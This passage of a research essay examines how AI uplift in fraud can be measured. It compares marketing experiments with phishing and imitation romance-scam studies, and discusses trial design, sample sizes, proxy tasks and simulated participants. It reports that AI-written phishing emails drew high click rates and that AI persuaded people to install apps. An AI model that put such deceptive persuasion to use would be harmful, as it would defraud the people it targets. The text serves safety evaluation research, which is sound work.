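| Single message | Skilled human | Clicks: no significant difference (Exner and colleagues); up to 19% more (NYU Stern) | Clicks: 54% v 54% (Heiding and colleagues) |
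| Single message | Generic message | Clicks: 6.5 points more for personalised video (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). Likes and shares: no significant gain for personalised text (El Fraihi and colleagues) | Clicks: 54% v 12% (Heiding and colleagues) |
| Conversation | Human | Donations: 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues) | App installations: 46% v 18% (Gressel and colleagues) |
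| Conversation | No live help | Sales: 16.3% more (Fang and colleagues) | – |
| Single message | None | – | Clicks: 4.5% of emails (Heiding and Lermen) |
| Answers to an offender | Experts' view of what a web search would find | – | Usability: 88.5% of answers refused or generic (Mai and colleagues) |
| Whole operation | Operations with no visible AI purchase | – | Revenue: $3.2 million v $719,000 (Burns Koven) |

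Only the first three rows have both marketing and scam results. In all three, the results are compatible in direction, with AI doing at least as well as the alternative. The clearest marketing test in which AI lost was the Ipsos comparison with big brands' commercials. It used video, which none of these scam experiments did.

The effect sizes agree best when single AI messages are compared with those written by skilled humans. Here, both the scam and marketing studies find little or no advantage for AI. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the phishing trial was so small that its result is also compatible with AI emails doing 50% better than the experts' emails, or much worse.

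AI's advantage over a generic message was much larger in the phishing trial than in the marketing studies. AI raised clicks by 42 percentage points in the phishing trial and by 6.5 points in the WhatsApp experiment, while El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant gain from personalisation. A prediction of the phishing result based on those marketing results would have been far too low. This is probably because the retailer's generic video came from a brand that its customers already knew, while the generic phishing email was reworded spam from a stranger.

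In the conversation studies, AI's lead over humans was larger in the imitation scam than in the fundraising, if we assume certain starting points for each. The AI raised donations by 3.2 times as much as the canvassers did, and it persuaded 2.5 times as many people to install an app as the human partners did. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because the first compares increases over a control group and the second compares totals. Gressel and colleagues had no group that received the request without a week of chatting first. If 10% of people would have installed the app anyway, the increases would be 36 points for the AI and 8 for the human partners, a ratio of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for donations. If the control group in the fundraising study gave 30 pence, the ratio of total donations was about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for app installs. The human partners' inexperience could by itself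 explain why AI's lead was larger in the scam.

The charity experiment also used a considerably newer model (Claude Opus 4.6) than the scam experiments (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A difference between a marketing result and a scam result may therefore come from the model instead of the task. None of these studies tested one model on honest and fraudulent versions of the same job and compared its results with those of one group of people doing both versions by hand.

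## How should tests of dangerous capabilities be designed?

Researchers could test whether AI's advantage at an honest job predicts its advantage at a fraudulent version of that job by giving both to the same model and to comparable groups of people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a general method for this kind of check. Their examples come mostly from biology, but fraud researchers face the same ethical limits.

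### Three conditions and a ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions. Some people do the task with ordinary tools such as web search, others do it with an AI model's help, and the model also does it alone. Comparing the two groups of people gives the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

The AI-only condition shows whether people add anything to the model's work or merely pass it on. This matters in fraud because if people add nothing, a criminal operation can leave them out and grow without hiring anyone.

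The phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues comes close to this design. Emails written by human experts and emails written by AI both had a click-through rate of 54%, while AI emails corrected by humans had a rate of 56%. U is therefore about 1.04, and the corrections were hardly worth the effort. Most marketing tests compare a person with an AI but don't test the two working together, which may be how a careful fraudster would work. Adding that third group requires 50% more participants.

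Like lift, the ratio doesn't show the starting rate, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 12% to 60% both give a U of 5. Vaccaro and colleagues also want to use it for quality scores, where it can depend on the scale's numbering. On the six-point scale that Mai and colleagues used to grade answers, going from 2 to 3 gives a U of 1.5. If the scale started at 0 instead of 1, the same improvement would go from 1 to 2, and U would be 2. The ratio is safer for quantities with a true zero, such as payments.

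If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest scrutiny. But if 12% of people can do a task without AI, a control group of five has a 53% chance of including none of them.

Developers' published ratios are also hard to interpret. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public evaluations, U was 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an Anthropic trial where people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. In a later Anthropic trial with the same kind of task, U was 1.5 for the same model. Neither report gave a sample size, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference is more than chance.

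### Choosing a safe substitute

A proxy task is a safe task that researchers study in place of a harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues would judge a proxy by how closely it resembles the harmful task and by how well uplift on it predicts uplift on related tasks.

To measure resemblance, they describe each task with 18 numbers between 0 and 1. These cover the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires and the risks it carries. A formula turns two such lists into a similarity score, *S*. Researchers would then collect many pairs of tasks, measure U on both tasks in each pair, and learn how similar two tasks must be before one predicts the other. The result would be a curve:

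Probability that the proxy is valid = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*S*))

In their worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials. The harmful task is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be used as weapons. They give the pair a similarity of 0.78 and set β₀ to 0.75 and β₁ to 1.59. The sum in the exponent is then 0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78 = 1.99, so the predicted probability is 0.88.

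The 0.88 isn't evidence of whether the proxy works, because Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the two coefficients for illustration. With those values, a proxy with no similarity to the harmful task would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and a perfect match would have a 91% chance. Readers can't check the similarity score of 0.78, because the paper doesn't give the weights used to calculate it. The printed formula for similarity also has a scaling error, since doubling every weight halves the score.

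In the inputs to the score, the two tasks differ by no more than 0.2 on any of the 14 features for thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features, such as how easily others could detect the activity and how far its effects could spread. Two tasks can therefore get a high overall score despite differing greatly in what makes one of them dangerous. A sales email and a phishing email would probably score high too, because they require similar writing and research.

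Fitting the curve to real data would require measuring U on harmful tasks, which proxies are meant to avoid. It would also take many studies. The paper's appendix counts a proxy as valid if uplift on the two tasks has a correlation of at least 0.25. By a standard calculation, reliably distinguishing a correlation of that size from zero takes about 200 pairs of tasks. The main text suggests a stricter standard, an R² above 0.25, or a correlation of about 0.5. That would still take about 46 pairs, and the paper's table of public evaluations has only nine rows.

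Technology companies face a safer version of this problem and have more data. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a good score in an offline evaluation is enough to release a change to an AI product without an A/B test. Changes in the score have to predict changes in what users do, across many past product changes of the same type. Matching human judgements of individual answers isn't enough. In 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, scores predicted user behaviour so weakly that Schultzberg's decision rule would have required an A/B test every time.

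Schultzberg also shows that noisy studies make a good proxy look weak. Suppose the true R² between proxy and outcome is 0.6, but chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in the proxy results and half of the variation in the outcomes. The observed R² will be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so this fairly strong proxy would narrowly miss the 0.25 standard. Researchers who validate proxies with small trials therefore need to correct for noise first.

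### A ladder of safe tasks

Researchers could partly address this problem by designing a series of safe tasks, each more realistic than the last, and checking whether AI's uplift on one task predicts its uplift on the next. For fraud, most of these tasks could come from the studies already discussed.

| Rung | Existing example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers to an offender's questions | Mai and colleagues | Anyone to deceive |
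| An honest request for money | Hackenburg and colleagues | Deception |
| Arguments for false answers in a quiz | Liu and colleagues | A false identity, and a real loss |
| A deceptive email with a harmless link | Heiding and colleagues | A request for money |
| A week of chat, then a request to install a harmless app | Gressel and colleagues | An unsolicited approach, and a real loss |

These studies used different models, baselines and participants, so they can't show how uplift changes from rung to rung. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat them with one model and one pool of people. Many companies already send their staff phishing tests, so researchers could also add a rung in which a company randomly assigns who gets a human-written email and who gets an AI-written one.

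Even a complete ladder of tests stops short of crime, so researchers would still have to assume how the results carry over to real crimes. That assumption would be much smaller than the one needed to extrapolate from a banner advertisement to a romance scam, and results from the lower rungs would help researchers judge it. If uplift changed little as the tasks became more deceptive and the requests more demanding, there would be less reason to expect a sudden change when the task was an actual crime.

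Biologists have begun to run a series of increasingly realistic tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and computer-based tasks, with ten people in one group and 47 in another. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks to work on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

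Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. AI models had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so anyone who judged the danger from those tests alone would have expected more. A ladder is useful because it can reveal this kind of failure before anyone relies on the lower rung. (The models date from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what current ones could do.)

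The task on each rung has to be hard enough that AI could measurably improve people's results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. They chose the task because it resembles work that could be useful to an attacker and is safe even if a beginner gets it wrong. But four of the five people without AI completed the first day successfully, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift. They suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit or mislabelled samples. A fraud study would have the same problem if its human-written email already fooled nearly everyone.

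The ladder's main drawback is how long it takes. Developers may replace the model before researchers reach the top rung, so it would make sense to run the whole ladder occasionally and only the quicker rungs for each new model.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and, in mid-2025, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. The researchers' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one of those who agreed to be interviewed worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems common inside AI companies.

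Interviewees said that people often confuse a model's present effect with its future one. A trial measures how well people use an AI now, but someone deciding whether to release it wants to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice. One interviewee thought that complete beginners might show little uplift at first but succeed six months later with the same model. Researchers can account for this by training participants before the trial, or by testing beginners and experienced users in separate groups and reporting each group's results. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training. Within the AI group, the heaviest users were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so using AI more may not be enough by itself.

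Studies often use stand-ins for the people of interest, even when those people are law-abiding. One interviewee used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Fraud researchers need stand-ins for both the criminals who write the messages and the victims who receive them. They can at least give the writers some of a fraudster's motivation by paying them according to results, as Liu and colleagues did.

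The model can also change during a study. An interviewee in cybersecurity noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the old version. If this happens halfway through a three-month trial, the trial measures a mixture of two models. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single study can settle whether a system is safe. One interviewee noted that researchers choose one route to the harm to keep a study manageable, and finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift through other routes. For example, a trial of phishing emails can't show whether a model helps criminals use cloned voices.

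### How many people a test needs

The size of a trial depends on the smallest effect it has to detect. To compare two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number *a* depends on how often the researcher will accept a false alarm, meaning a significant result when AI makes no difference. It is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% level. The number *b* depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real effect. It is 1.645 for the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

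With the phishing trial's rates of 12% for generic emails and 54% for AI-written ones, *n* = 13 × 0.354 ÷ 0.1764, or about 26 people per group. The next table applies the formula to smaller effects and other starting rates.

| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | U | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 54% | 4.5 | 26 |
| 12% | 24% | 2 | 260 |
| 12% | 14.3% | 1.19 | 5,700 |
| 54% | 64.3% | 1.19 | 590 |
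| 1% | 1.19% | 1.19 | 78,000 |

The phishing trial, with about 25 people per group, was therefore about the right size to detect a difference between AI-written and generic scam emails, but more than 200 times too small to reliably detect a 19% lift on a 12% baseline. A study with the median 110 people, split evenly, could reliably detect only a rise from 12% to about 41% or more.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against aiming for statistical power, because they think people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They think a small study should instead describe in detail where AI helped and where it didn't. In their own pilot, three of five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. They still learned from watching people use AI. While designing the study,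 they found that a version of ChatGPT with audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

Their argument is reasonable for laboratory work. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could spend up to 156 hours each in the lab, so a trial with thousands of people is not feasible. The argument is much weaker for phishing, because a company that already sends its staff test emails could send 11,400 of them at little extra cost. Long imitation romance scams fall in between, and a small descriptive study may be the best available for them.

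### What a small study can rule out

A study that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that the effect is zero. The useful number is the upper end of the confidence interval, because it shows how large the effect could still be. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a fivefold increase very unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubling.

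The trial was less informative than planned because the researchers overestimated how many people would succeed. They expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, detecting a doubling with 95% power would take about 530 people per group, and the trial had 76 or 77. Even if none of ten volunteers manages a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

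Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for declaring a model safe. Researchers should decide in advance how much uplift would matter, and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. The choice of threshold is therefore very important. They suggest a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The phishing AI, with a U of 4.5, would fall below it. That threshold seems far too high for fraud, since a gain of a fifth across millions of messages could mean many more victims.

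Developers' own thresholds are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a safety policy that sets its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, interprets "material" as statistically significant and of meaningful size. Someone still has to decide what size is meaningful, preferably before seeing the results.

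### Missed dangers and false alarms

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety tests should reverse these priorities, because overlooking a dangerous model can do more harm than holding back a safe one. Their own standard sets both risks at 5%. A full reversal would accept a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Detecting the 19% lift on a 12% baseline would then take about 3,750 people per group, compared with 3,400 under the convention and 5,700 under their standard.

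Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and holding back a safe one does 5. With the conventional error rates, a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of flagging a safe one, the expected harm from errors is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 5, or about 2.2 units per model. Swapping the two rates lowers it to 1.4. But if releasing a dangerous model does only 10 units of harm, the conventional rates are better, with an expected harm of about 0.4 units, compared with 0.95 for the swapped rates.

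The right balance depends on the harm. An engineered pandemic can't be undone, but fraud losses build up gradually, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it once the damage becomes visible. A developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, which is a reason to demand higher statistical power from tests before that kind of release.

Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once, because these can hide real risks. Without strict corrections, though, false alarms are more common. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected results.

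### Baselines, stages and subgroups

The tools a control group can use should depend on the decision the test will inform. A developer deciding whether to release a new model wants to know how much it adds to the models criminals already have. A government estimating how much AI has increased fraud needs a comparison with no AI. Suppose 12% of targets respond when a fraudster uses no AI, 30% when the fraudster uses an older free model, and 54% when the fraudster uses the new one. U is 4.5 compared with no AI and 1.8 compared with the older model.

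If every test compares a new model only with the best tools already available, each model may add little while the total help from AI keeps growing. Someone interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by including both a fixed control group without AI and one with the best existing tools, though this requires recruiting another group.

Keeping AI away from a control group is also becoming harder. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Poor reporting is another problem. *Position*, a paper on comparisons between people and AI, reviews 115 human baselines and argues that existing methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough.

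Because a fraud can fail at any of several stages, researchers should report the results for each one. Hong and colleagues broke four of their laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The final success rates didn't show this progress, but researchers should report them too, because the step results alone would exaggerate it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. In a fraud study, that would mean testing whether AI can get a reply, and separately whether it can get a payment from people who have already replied.

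Trials should also report results for subgroups, because researchers can reweight an average to fit a fraudster's targets only if the trial measured what makes people susceptible. If AI's effect differs between two equal halves of the sample by as much as its overall effect, detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroup differences only in the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones, and found none. Researchers can probably recruit enough people to test only one or two characteristics properly, and loneliness or skill at spotting scams may be better choices than age. They would also need to repeat the test for different kinds of fraud, because Akbulut and colleagues' results carried over poorly from finance to health.

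### Registration and reporting

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data. It stops researchers from choosing the most alarming or most reassuring result afterwards. Publishing a plan for testing dangerous abilities could give criminals ideas, so Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep the plans in secure registers and review the methods. This would cause delays, and developers often have tight release schedules.

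Researchers can have good reasons to change a plan, but readers can judge the change only if they can compare it with the original. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the standard for success on one task after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew which results came from the AI group, and they disclosed the change.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 things a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote these for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for a model, and give only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. For those, they recommend explaining:

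- how the researchers chose the task, and whether they consulted experts
- how they recruited participants, and what those participants already knew
- which effects the sample was too small to detect
- what the control group could use, and how the researchers prevented cheating
- which models participants used, with what safeguards, tools and training

The 28 criteria for benchmarks would also be useful here. One is to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set those thresholds before running the test. Another is to describe any serious disagreement among staff about what the results mean. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it. The criteria measure how openly a developer reports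 a test, so a bad test can still meet all of them.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

If AI models could play the targets, a researcher could test thousands of scam messages without deceiving anyone. Marketers similarly hope to replace people with AI models in A/B tests. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, examined this idea in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They took 417 Upworthy experiments that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click-through rate ten times, and averaged the answers.

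Phrasing the headline as a question lowered the click-through rate among real readers by 0.116 percentage points. The model correctly predicted a fall, but of only 0.045 points, 39% of the actual size. Underestimating the effect of a dangerous message in this way would make it look safer than it is. Simulated judgements can also overestimate effects. An AI judge predicted more clicks for advertisements made with AI than they got on X.

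Persson and colleagues then used data from real readers to correct the predictions. Their two best methods gave falls of 0.079 and 0.072 points. They say this closes the gap, since neither figure differs significantly from the real fall, but both are still only about two thirds as large.

The correction works only if the simulated response captures everything about the message that affects real people, and if the relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a blog post about the research, points out that nobody can confirm these conditions for a new kind of treatment without testing it on people. It also describes the headlines as a near-ideal case, because they are short texts and the outcome is a click.

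A scam is very different from that case. Researchers could use advertising data to correct the responses of simulated victims, but this assumes that simulated and real responses are related in the same way for advertisements and scams. To check that assumption, they would need real people's responses to scams, which the simulations were meant to replace.

Persson and colleagues also consider how large a human pilot study to run alongside a simulation. A larger pilot is worth paying for when a wrong decision would have serious consequences, when the simulation's error could be large, and when the treatment is unlike earlier ones. A test of how much a new model helps with fraud could easily meet all three conditions.

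Simulated people can still help researchers prepare a study. Spotify suggests using them to discard weak ideas before a real test, and one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested testing a study's design on AI agents to find faults cheaply. A fraud researcher could use them to narrow a thousand messages down to ten, then test those on volunteers.

### What marketing results are good for

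Marketing results have at least three proper uses, one of which is ranking models by how persuasive they are. If several models write for the same audience under the same instructions, their ranking doesn't depend on the human baseline, which causes many problems elsewhere. The researcher has to control who sees which message, to prevent divergent delivery, and use large samples. Distinguishing a model that persuades 66% of people from one that persuades 61% takes about 2,400 people per model, but the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had about 80 per condition.

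Ranking models by persuasiveness doesn't show which are most dangerous, because they also differ in what they refuse to do. In the evaluation by Mai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave would-be fraudsters less usable help than a much weaker model without safeguards did.

A company could also run the same sales test on every new model and alert safety researchers if the results suddenly improve. It should keep an older model in the test for comparison, because results can change even when the model hasn't, as they did for the AI system that made the Instagram advertisements. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that such comparisons are easy because companies often release new systems to a few customers at a time. A sudden improvement would be a reason to run the more realistic tests straight away. But a sales test can't detect improvements in abilities that honest sellers don't need,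 such as faking an identity.

A marketing experiment can also measure how much AI changes the share of recipients who respond, which is one factor in a larger estimate. This factor should be entered as a range, and a ratio of 1 to 1.2 would be reasonable for a single AI message compared with a skilled human's. In the phishing cost model, the volume ratio ranged from 2.7 to 30, depending on how much human work each click still required. Multiplying the two ranges gives a total between 2.7 and 36. Knowing that the response ratio was exactly 1.1 would narrow the total only to between 3 and 33, so the next study should measure how much of the work after a click AI can do.

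Using a weak marketing result to clear a model would be a mistake. If a developer runs the full set of tests only on models that do well at selling, nobody will find out whether the others are dangerous. Schultzberg describes the same problem in product testing, where a company that stops running A/B tests on changes with good scores can't tell when the scores stop predicting anything. The company can solve this by testing a random sample of those changes anyway. A developer could do the same with models that have weak marketing results, though some of these expensive studies would find nothing.
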